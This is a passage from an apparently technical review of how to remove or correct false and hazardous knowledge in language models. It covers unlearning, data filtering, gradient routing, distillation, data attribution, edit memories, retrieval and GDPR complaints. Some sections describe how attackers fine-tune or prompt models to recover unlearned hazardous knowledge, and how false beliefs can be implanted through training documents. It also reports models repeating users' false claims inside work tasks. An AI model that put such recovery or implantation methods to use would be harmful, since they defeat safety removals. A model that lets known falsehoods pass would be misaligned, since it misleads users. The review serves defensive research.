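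Dual-constrained erasure had only a slight advantage over CIR, which ended at 33.4 per cent on biology and 27.1 per cent on security. CIR's security result was slightly better than the new method's. Dual-constrained erasure also uses CIR's unlearning loss, so it is hard to say how much the two limits add to its results on facts.

The retraining was also light. Li and colleagues used a random fifth of the forget set and trained a small set of added weights for three passes, and they don't describe a held-back group. In the longer and broader test by Xiao and colleagues, the score for CIR with MLP breaking rose from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent on the security questions, although under the lighter test the knowledge had seemed not to return at all. The models and questions differ slightly, but dual-constrained erasure needs to go through the harder test before anyone can call it durable.

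Outside researchers have so far tested mainly the older methods. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's developers had released. They also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, after searching widely for suitable training settings. CIR held up fairly well in two outside studies. Only the teams that designed MCU and dual-constrained erasure have reported results for them.

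### Who can bring the knowledge back

The risk depends on what people can do with the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it for as long as they like, compress it, or compare it with an earlier version if the developer published one. An unlearning method for open models therefore has to survive retraining by someone who knows how the method works and can try many settings.

Users of a hosted model normally can't change its weights, but they can question it as often as the service allows. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated prompts recovered 54 per cent of the unlearned knowledge without access to the weights. They also report that some models failed on a full question but answered correctly when given only part of it. Tests that alter the numbers representing the prompt inside the model can make it produce facts it has never learned, so a positive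 result from them doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there.

Only the developer of a hosted model can train it further, so the main danger is that later training will bring back unlearned knowledge by accident. People who can only file removal requests may also do harm. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that unlearning one entity can leave a model giving fluent but wrong answers about another.

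Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be good enough for many products if the model doesn't give the unwanted answer when people use it as expected. This is easier to achieve for a hosted model, since its developer can check every new version before release.

### A true answer instead of silence

Most of these experiments remove dangerous or private knowledge, which succeeds if the model can then only guess. A developer correcting a false belief also has to teach the model the true answer, and that training might bring back the false one.

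"The Varne Bridge opened in 1936" scores 0.97 against the same sentence with 1926 on Yoon and colleagues' similarity measure, because only one character differs. A correction therefore has almost exactly the form that best revives suppressed answers. Unlike the sentences about other authors, though, it also teaches a competing answer. The football rumours show that a model can still give the old claim some of the time. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues taught their models a new answer after unlearning, so it is unclear whether their defences would still work after this step.

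Fang and colleagues come closest to the task of correcting false beliefs, because they trained their models on accurate descriptions while unlearning the false ones. Their results suggest that a correction can resist relearning if the method is designed for that. Deeb and Roger's test of training models on wrong answers is less encouraging. This training resembles a correction in reverse, and the models retained the original answers. But it taught several different wrong answers to each question instead of one consistent replacement. A correction repeated in thousands of varied documents might displace the old answer more fully.

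Deliberate attackers also pose a different danger. Removing the details of a weapon from a model keeps them from someone who doesn't have them, but anyone who wants a model to say 1926 already knows the false date. With access to the weights, they can train it in even after perfect removal, as Slocum and colleagues did with other falsehoods. For false beliefs, removal matters mainly because it would stop the old answer from returning by accident.

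Deeb and Roger's design could show whether a correction has removed an error from the model. A developer who has corrected 100 of the guidebook's wrong dates could train a copy of the model on 80 of them and ask about the other 20. If the copy gives the guidebook's dates for those 20 as well, the corrections had only hidden the errors.

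## Filtering the data and training again

The most thorough remedy for a false belief is to remove the false text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. A model that never learned the guidebook's dates has no old answer for later training to bring back. Developers already filter their data for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters that remove duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but such filters don't check whether a date is right.

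### How a filter works

A filter can miss bad documents or remove good ones. Two measures capture these errors:

recall = (bad documents removed) / (all bad documents)

precision = (bad documents removed) / (all documents removed)

A pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so most of the checking has to be very cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to stop models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. It has three steps:

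1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects. After a second check, this gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A text search flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed and needed no further check.
3. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored the flagged ones, and the filter removed those above a threshold.

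The team also tried a stricter version that removed everything flagged in step 2. In tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test set included many harmless documents chosen for containing blocked terms, so precision on ordinary web text may differ. Adding step 3 keeps many of the harmless documents but also lets more harmful ones through. The threshold controls this trade-off. For the data used in the final phase of training, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2 per cent of documents, while 0.0105 removed 5 per cent.

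The full filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which adds 0.83 per cent to the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of the filter's operations went on generating examples to train the small model. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but a developer correcting a finished model has to pay for the whole training run again. The pretraining runs in this study cost $476,000 in total, for models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights.

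### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering. They tested for the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary multiple-choice test, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a test that scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test. The table gives the results in per cent, with MMLU as the measure of general knowledge.

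| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, with the small model added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and small model throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The filtered models' scores fell to about chance on the harder test but stayed above chance on multiple choice. The team attributes the above-chance scores partly to general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The blocklist alone also lowered scores by 1.7 points on MMLU, which includes some biology.

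Later training did not easily restore the knowledge. The team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal numbers for chosen subjects.

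The filtered models could still use the knowledge missing from their training data when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

These experiments removed hazardous knowledge, most of it true, so only some of the results apply to false beliefs. The Wikipedia result is the most useful because it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can't accidentally bring back what a model never learned. The resistance to deliberate retraining probably wouldn't carry over to false beliefs, because dangerous biology takes a lot of text to teach, while Slocum and colleagues implanted single false claims with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A model that had never read the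 guidebook could also repeat its date if a user pasted in the page, but it could use a page from the town archive just as well.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on deliberately false text. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training, hoping to displace the real knowledge. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the models learned enough vocabulary from the papers to guess better, and that the errors, which were made up separately for each paper, didn't form a coherent false belief.

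### Why truth is harder to filter than a subject

A subject filter selects pages by their words, and true and false pages about the Varne Bridge use the same words. Suppose 1,000 pages wrongly say the bridge opened in 1926 and 250 correctly say 1936. A blocklist that catches 98 per cent of pages about the opening removes 980 of the false pages and 245 of the true ones. That leaves 20 false pages and 5 true ones, so the false share is still 80 per cent. The model might now see too few pages to learn either date, but it would be no more likely to learn the right one.

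The filter would have to judge each claim, and language models do this poorly without help. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) tested how well models label claims as true, false or unverifiable. It used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, with 100 as a perfect score. Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, scored 26.5 from memory and 63.1 when given related fact-checks. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 30.3 to 52.6. Newer models may do better, but fact-checks exist only for claims that somebody has already investigated, and these rarely include details such as a bridge's opening date.

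A developer could instead filter the data using a model's own judgement of what is true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared this with checking claims against outside documents when selecting fine-tuning data. The data chosen by the model's own judgement contained fewer claims that the documents supported, yet training on it produced more factual answers. This is promising for catching scattered errors, but less so for a falsehood that the judging model has also learned. A model that dates the bridge to 1926 would tend to keep the guidebook and discard the archive.

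A filter for a false claim can also catch pages that refute it. For example, a filter for the false date would match an article headed "No, the Varne Bridge did not open in 1926". Removing the article loses one of the few pages that give the right year, but keeping it is also risky, because Slocum and colleagues found that models can absorb a claim from documents that label it false. A filter that only checked figures would let through pages whose figures are right but whose story is wrong, such as the bushfire passages by Tian and Rizoiu, which gave the correct count but described arrests for arson.

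Removing part of a page may do less damage than removing all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights after filtering medical content out of the training text, either as whole documents or as single tokens. In one version of token filtering, the model still processes the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a neutral marker replaces them. With the second version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also did less harm to related knowledge of biology. In the bridge example, token filtering could remove the wrong year from a travel article and keep the rest, if something could identify the year as wrong.

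Not every error needs filtering. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer, though this may fail when the errors agree with one another. Part of the reason can be simple arithmetic. Suppose half of the pages are right and the other half are spread evenly over N different wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives

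P(right answer) = 0.5 and P(each wrong answer) = 0.5/N

If the wrong pages are split evenly among five years, the right year leads by 50 per cent to 10. If they all copy the same guidebook, there is only one wrong year (N = 1), and it ties with the right one. A developer with limited resources should therefore look first for errors that many pages share.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

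Filtering has to happen before training, and bad data that nobody has identified stays in. A newer approach trains on everything but confines what the model learns from chosen text to a small set of weights that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea. During training, the method sets parts of each document's gradient to zero, so that the document changes only the weights chosen for it.

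Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They set aside a small part of each layer and treated three groups of articles differently:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the weights set aside.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the software switched those weights off, so the model learned to work without them.
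- The rest trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero and then fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched an unfiltered model in the subject. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

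This method also tolerates missed labels, which filtering does not. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once training on the labelled text has stored Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

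In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with a separate removable module for each subject. With half the labels missing, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. With complete labels, the method closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The team does not know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing during fine-tuning on models with up to 32 billion weights.

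These methods need labels while the model is learning, but developers often discover an error only afterwards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many parallel parts, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts, trains the model so that hazardous text changes only those, and then deletes them. On a test of hazardous biology, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2 per cent before REX and 32.4 per cent after it. Further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text raised the score to 42.8 per cent. After RMU, the best of nine other methods, further training raised it from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent.

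The comparison is uneven because REX puts the extra experts back before the further training and deletes them again at the end, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training revives. That suits a developer who keeps updating a model, but the comparison doesn't show how well the released version, without those experts, would withstand fine-tuning by someone else.

All these experiments removed whole subjects or behaviours. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, at a single model size. A false fact would be harder to separate from the true one it contradicts. Unlabelled Spanish text looks like labelled Spanish text, but an unlabelled page that gives a date as 1926 also looks like one that gives it as 1936, so the removable weights might learn both dates. Labelling by source could be more practical. A developer could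 train removable weights on all text from doubtful websites and delete those weights if the sites proved unreliable, though this would also remove any true information the weights held.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to show that a model's weights can keep knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second, the ideal teacher, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the ideal teacher until their outputs almost matched. When they fine-tuned this model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the ideal teacher could learn it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same teacher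 learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did, because its weights had never held any knowledge of the language.

In practice, no ideal teacher exists, because making one means filtering the data and retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student copied its silence about the unwanted subject without copying the hidden knowledge. Training the student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

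θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ_unlearned is the teacher's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The student then imitates the teacher until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the knowledge to be kept, or until the training data runs out.

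A larger α makes the old knowledge harder to recover but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The saving is modest for a developer who has already trained the first model. But many developers distil their models anyway to make smaller, cheaper versions, and unlearning before that step adds little computation.

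The strong results come from models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data.

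For a false belief, the teacher could be a corrected model that answers "1936", so the student would learn the true date as well as lose the false one. Lee and colleagues did not test this. The student learns whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, so the teacher's correction has to be consistent before the student's training begins. If the teacher gives the right year but still gives 2026 as the centenary, the student can learn that mistake too.

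### Tracing a belief to its sources

Filtering would be easier if a developer could start from a wrong answer and find the documents that caused it. Data attribution attempts this. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had been absent or had counted for more or less. Retraining without each document in turn would settle the question but is far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

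influence of document z on an answer = ∇ℓ(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The two gradients, ∇ℓ, show how to change the weights to make the answer or the document more probable. If they point in similar directions, learning the document helped to produce the answer. H describes how the training loss curves around the finished weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can calculate it in full. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes approximations, such as EK-FAC, that make the calculation practical for language models.

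The estimates remain unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks, and adds that many of the less demanding versions still need prohibitive amounts of computation and memory. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead train the model slightly towards an answer and slightly away from it, then look for the training texts on which its predictions change most. They report better results than earlier methods but call the general problem open.

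Repeated errors are especially hard to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests attribution methods on invented facts, which a model could only have learned from documents the researchers wrote. It examines why accuracy falls when several documents state the same fact or when distracting documents are present. The difficulty with repeated facts comes partly from how influence is defined. When many pages repeat the wrong date for the Varne Bridge, each has an influence close to zero, even though together they caused the error.

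A text search for "Varne Bridge" and "1926" may therefore find more of the pages that caused the error than attribution would. Attribution could add pages that support the date without stating it, such as a report on the bridge's ninetieth anniversary in 2016. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explaining why certain examples mattered, because the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. If the explanation is that hundreds of sites copied one guidebook, the developer can write a filter for all of them. Text search and attribution both require the original training data, which a company that downloads somebody else's model usually doesn't have.

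## Correcting answers from outside the weights

A company that downloads somebody else's model can't filter its training data, and a company that rents access to a hosted model usually can't edit its weights. Both can still change the model's input or check its answer before the user sees it. These methods leave the old belief in place, so a model that learned 1926 for the Varne Bridge still has that date in its weights. The correction works only when the surrounding software applies it to the right questions.

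### Instructions and output filters

The simplest correction is a line in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. A line such as "The Varne Bridge opened in 1936, not 1926" is present for every question, so the correction doesn't depend on a trigger that could miss a relevant one, and deleting the line undoes it at once. The model may still disregard the line. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models often dropped a claim when someone challenged it. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) write in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* that relying only on prompts written for editing may also lower a model's general performance. The method can't handle a long list either, since ten thousand corrections of 20 tokens each would add 200,000 tokens to every question.

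An output filter is software that checks each finished answer and, if the answer matches a rule, blocks it or asks the model to try again. A rule for answers that contain both "Varne Bridge" and "1926" would catch the plainest form of the error, but it would miss an answer that puts the bridge's centenary in 2026. Like a filter on training data, the rule would also block text that refutes the false date. Removing the rule brings the old answers back. A filter that only blocks leaves the user with no date, so it suits dangerous or defamatory claims better than ordinary mistakes.

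### Memories that decide when a correction applies

An edit memory stores many corrections outside the original weights and applies one only when a question seems to need it. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, designed, adds three parts to an unchanged model: a list of corrections in plain text, a classifier and a second, smaller language model. For each new question x, the classifier estimates the probability g that a stored correction z applies. The system takes the correction with the highest probability, z\*, and answers with

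h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

where h is the small model, which reads the correction and the question together, and f is the original model. If the classifier misses a question about the Varne Bridge, the original model answers it and says 1926.

Most of SERAC's errors on difficult questions came from the classifier. It recognised 98.5 per cent of simple rewordings but only 85.5 per cent of harder questions, such as true-or-false versions of the corrected fact. When the classifier passed on the right correction for a hard question, the small model answered correctly 98.7 per cent of the time. The classifier wrongly applied a correction to only 3.3 per cent of closely related questions, but the small model answered just 4.2 per cent of such questions correctly, so a false trigger nearly always produced an error.

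Corrections involving figures are particularly difficult. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a classifier that reduces each text to a single list of numbers may not distinguish a report of 105,000 deaths from one of 111,000. A slower classifier that processes the question and the correction together raised SERAC's success on the hard questions from 92.1 to 98.3 per cent.

A developer can undo a SERAC correction by deleting its entry. The classifier scores each entry separately, regardless of the order they were added, so later corrections don't interfere with the deletion. But the list can grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, so the developer could empty the list. The corrections would then be in the copy's weights, where they would be as hard to remove as any other learned fact.

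GRACE also leaves the weights unchanged, but it makes its corrections inside the model, using a codebook attached to one layer (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). Each entry holds the list of numbers that reached this layer when the model got a question wrong, a replacement for the layer's output that leads to the right answer, and a radius. When a new question's numbers fall within the radius of the nearest entry, the model uses the replacement. Otherwise it uses the layer's normal output.

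Suppose the entry for the Varne Bridge has a radius of 1. A reworded question at a distance of 0.8 gets the corrected answer, while one at 1.4 gets the model's original answer. A developer then corrects the date of another bridge, and that question lies 1.2 from the Varne entry. If both entries had a radius of 1, they would overlap. Because their answers differ, GRACE cuts both radii to 0.6, half the distance between them. The rewording at 0.8 no longer triggers the Varne correction. A new correction can therefore switch off an older one for some wordings without changing the older entry's answer.

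In a test with a small question-answering model, GRACE needed only 137 codebook entries for 1,000 corrections, because similar questions with the same answer could share one. The model's score on its original test fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69, and the edited model took about 1.3 times as long to run. A developer can detach the codebook, inspect it and undo edits without affecting the model. But correcting one answer doesn't update related ones. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID doesn't change the model's answer for the second-to-last pandemic, which should now be swine flu.

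Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, found that GRACE recognised few rewordings in a larger model. After 1,000 corrections to LLaMA-2-7B, it answered 93 per cent of the original questions correctly but only 8 per cent of reworded ones. Their alternative, WISE, copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy on the corrections. To choose between the original matrix W and the copy W′, it calculates

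Δ(x) = ‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖

where a(x) is the list of numbers that enters the matrix. Δ measures how differently the two matrices would treat the question. Training makes it large for corrected questions and small for unrelated ones. WISE uses the copy when Δ is above the smallest value recorded for any correction, and the original matrix when it is not, so a miss again brings back the old answer.

WISE scored 77 per cent on the original questions and 72 per cent on rewordings, and it left all the unrelated answers in the test unchanged. A developer can discard the copy to get the original model back, but cannot remove one correction on its own, as GRACE allows, because the copy blends all the corrections together.

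### Half a million changes to Wikidata

A product that has to keep up with the world needs many more than a thousand corrections. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a far larger test, WikiBigEdit, built from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The researchers' software compared successive copies from between February and July 2024 and turned new or altered entries into 506,035 questions with answers. The five models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, failed on 82 per cent of these questions before any update.

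The team fed the changes to the models in eight batches and compared knowledge editing, continual fine-tuning with LoRA, and retrieval. For retrieval, they stored the questions and answers outside the model and, for each new question, put the two most similar entries in the prompt.

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within the first few hundred changes. WISE avoided collapse but steadily lost its corrections, and within 10,000 changes the model was back to about its original accuracy. Plain fine-tuning did better than the editing methods for roughly the first 100,000 changes and then declined too. Fine-tuning stayed effective across the whole series when the team blended the weights from each round of training with the earlier ones. Blended fine-tuning was therefore the best option in the study for a developer who can't accept slower answers.

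Retrieval was clearly the most accurate, though it took up to twice as long to answer. It scored almost 100 per cent on the stored questions, 78.6 per cent on rewordings and 66.2 per cent on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. The first score is weak evidence of accuracy, since the store contained those exact questions and their answers. Thede and colleagues also tested older editing methods, but not AlphaEdit or the running totals that Liu and colleagues later used to keep a long series of edits stable.

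In this design, the search always returns two entries. If it misses the right one, the model has to answer from its weights with irrelevant text in its context. Misses became more common as the store grew, because the search had more similar entries to confuse with the right one. Accuracy on reworded questions about early changes therefore fell with each new batch, even though the corrections themselves were intact. A developer can still undo any correction by deleting its entry.

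When a question required combining two facts, the search found both in only 10 per cent of cases, and even then the models often failed to put them together. Accuracy on these questions barely changed after the updates. For example, Wikidata records that the podcast takes its name from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the product that gave podcasts their name doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar text is unlikely to find the second fact. Similarly, a stored note that the Varne Bridge opened in 1936 might not help a user who asks which president was in office when it opened.

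### Rewriting the documents

A document store can also contain outdated or false statements, and ordinary retrieval adds new documents without removing those statements. If the store still contains the travel article that says 1926, the search may return that article along with the archive's page, or instead of it.

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ERASE, which revises the store whenever a new document arrives. The store holds short statements, each with a record of when it was known to be true or false. ERASE finds the statements most similar to the new document, and a language model decides whether the document supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. ERASE marks contradicted statements as false or, where possible, rewrites them. If the store says that Mary and Bob work at UPS and a new document reports that UPS has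 fired Mary, the statement becomes "Bob works at UPS". Finally, ERASE adds the facts from the new document.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles about facts that had changed, such as who held an office. By the end of the series, Mixtral 8x7B answered about 13 percentage points more questions correctly with ERASE than with ordinary retrieval, and Llama 3 8B about 6 points more. In a second test, on invented conversations, ERASE raised Llama's accuracy from 55.2 to 65.2 per cent on facts that had changed at least twice, but lowered it from 84.4 to 82 per cent on facts that had never changed.

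Changes that a new document only implies remained difficult. If Bob says he has moved to Google, the store should also record that he is no longer Jane's colleague. On questions about such changes, where the facts had changed at least twice, Mixtral scored 27.2 per cent with ERASE, 30.2 per cent with a version that stored the same kind of short statements but never revised them, and 54.3 per cent with the whole conversation in the prompt. ERASE often failed to find the statements that needed changing. The two models tested are weak by present standards, and Li and colleagues expect better ones to make fewer of these errors.

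Undoing a revision is harder than deleting a document. A statement that ERASE marks as false stays in the store with its dates, so a developer can reverse the decision. But when ERASE rewrites a statement, the old version is lost unless the developer keeps a log or a backup. Li and colleagues warn that a model's mistakes could build up as it makes more revisions, and that a false document could lead ERASE to change true statements to agree with it. If the guidebook's new edition arrived after the archive's page, the system might replace the correct year, 1936, with 1926 throughout the store.

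### When the model and the document disagree

Fetching the right correction doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where the prompt supports one answer and the weights another. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's classifier but gave the chosen correction to the original model instead of the small one. Success fell from 98.6 to 48.7 per cent on ordinary questions and from 91.3 to 27.8 per cent on hard ones. Unlike the original, the small model had been trained to answer from corrections.

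Newer chat models use documents much better. Gu and colleagues found that giving an unedited Llama 3 a passage that supported the right answer worked better than any edit. But because these models readily follow the prompt, they are also vulnerable to false pages that a search returns. Combining retrieval with a long series of weight edits may make this worse, since Anand found that edited models became worse at judging conflicting documents.

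Jung and colleagues try to settle the conflict in favour of the correction. Their system, LightEdit, searches a list of corrections, and a classifier discards those that don't bear on the question. If none is left, the unedited model answers as usual. Otherwise, the correction goes into the prompt, and the system adjusts how likely the model is to choose each possible first token of the answer. In simplified form, it ranks tokens by

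score = log P(token, with the correction in the prompt) − α × log P(token, without it)

where α sets how strongly to count the old preference against a token. Suppose that, even with the correction in the prompt, the model gives "1926" a probability of 50 per cent and "1936" 40 per cent, and that without it the figures are 80 and 15 per cent. Treating each year as one token and setting α to 0.5, "1926" scores −0.58 and "1936" scores 0.03, so the model gives the right year.

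On zsRE, LightEdit correctly answered 95.4 per cent of the corrected questions and 94.8 per cent of their rewordings, and it changed almost no unrelated answers. AlphaEdit scored 91.4 and 57.3 per cent in the same test and changed most of the unrelated answers. GRACE scored 28.5 per cent, no better than the unedited model, although Wang and colleagues had measured 93 per cent on questions from the same dataset. This large gap between the two teams' results is a reason to test an edit memory on the model that will use it.

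### False premises in routine tasks

The methods so far are meant for a user who asks a question. Users also make false statements while asking for something else, and a model may repeat them even if it would answer a direct question correctly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented eight models with 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside ordinary work requests. In the Varne Bridge example, such a request might ask for a brochure about the bridge, "which opened in 1926".

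The table shows how often each model corrected the claim. The last column gives the share of claims that the model corrected when they appeared alone but not when they appeared in a task.

| Model | Corrected on its own (%) | Corrected in a task (%) | Let pass in a task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 10.0 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 15.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 13.7 | 82.9 |
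| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 17.3 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3 | 50.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 52.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 68.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 79.7 | 19.3 |

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The requests discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that stayed silent was partly following instructions. The team also wrote up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and models typically let a claim pass within one to four attempts, so the rate for a single request may be lower. Even so, a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to whether it will correct the same claim when writing a brochure.

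Chen and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 claims that the model had corrected when they stood alone but let pass when they were part of a task. The model's internal numbers for the words of the claim were almost identical in both cases, and it assigned those words about the same low probability. But in the early layers, the model gave the claim only about 0.6 times as much attention when it was part of a task. By the middle layers, the numbers that lead to a correction differed from those that lead to compliance. The team concludes that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. The low probability of the words is only weak evidence of detection, because true but unusual statements are improbable too. The model's correction of the same claims when they stood alone is better evidence.

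One of the team's two remedies adds a fixed list of numbers to a middle layer while the model writes. The team obtained the list by averaging the difference between the two cases, so adding it pushes the model towards correcting claims. On Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of claims corrected from 0 to 58.2 per cent. The weights stay the same, and a developer can switch the addition off at any time. But the list contains no facts. It makes the model more willing to state what it has learned, so a model that has learned 1926 might "correct" a user who rightly says 1936.

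### The legal right to a correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors about them corrected. Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has used these rules against OpenAI twice.

The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned the birth date of noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, noyb said that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of admitting that it didn't have the information, and that OpenAI refused to correct or erase it, saying this was impossible. OpenAI's position, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*, was that it could block the information in response to certain prompts but couldn't change what was already in the system. OpenAI was therefore offering a filter,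 while the law provides for rectification. Noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate and impose a fine. It is unclear whether the authority has reached a decision.

The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results.

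By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports noyb's objection that the false information was still in the system. If so, retrieval had only hidden the claim, which could return whenever the model answered without searching. But the model may never have stored the claim. A model can generate a false accusation by combining a few real details with a familiar kind of news story, and a single answer doesn't show that it would repeat the accusation if the question were worded differently. If ChatGPT invented the story this way, no document or fact about a murder needs deleting, and the remedy would be to train the model to say when it doesn't know who someone is.

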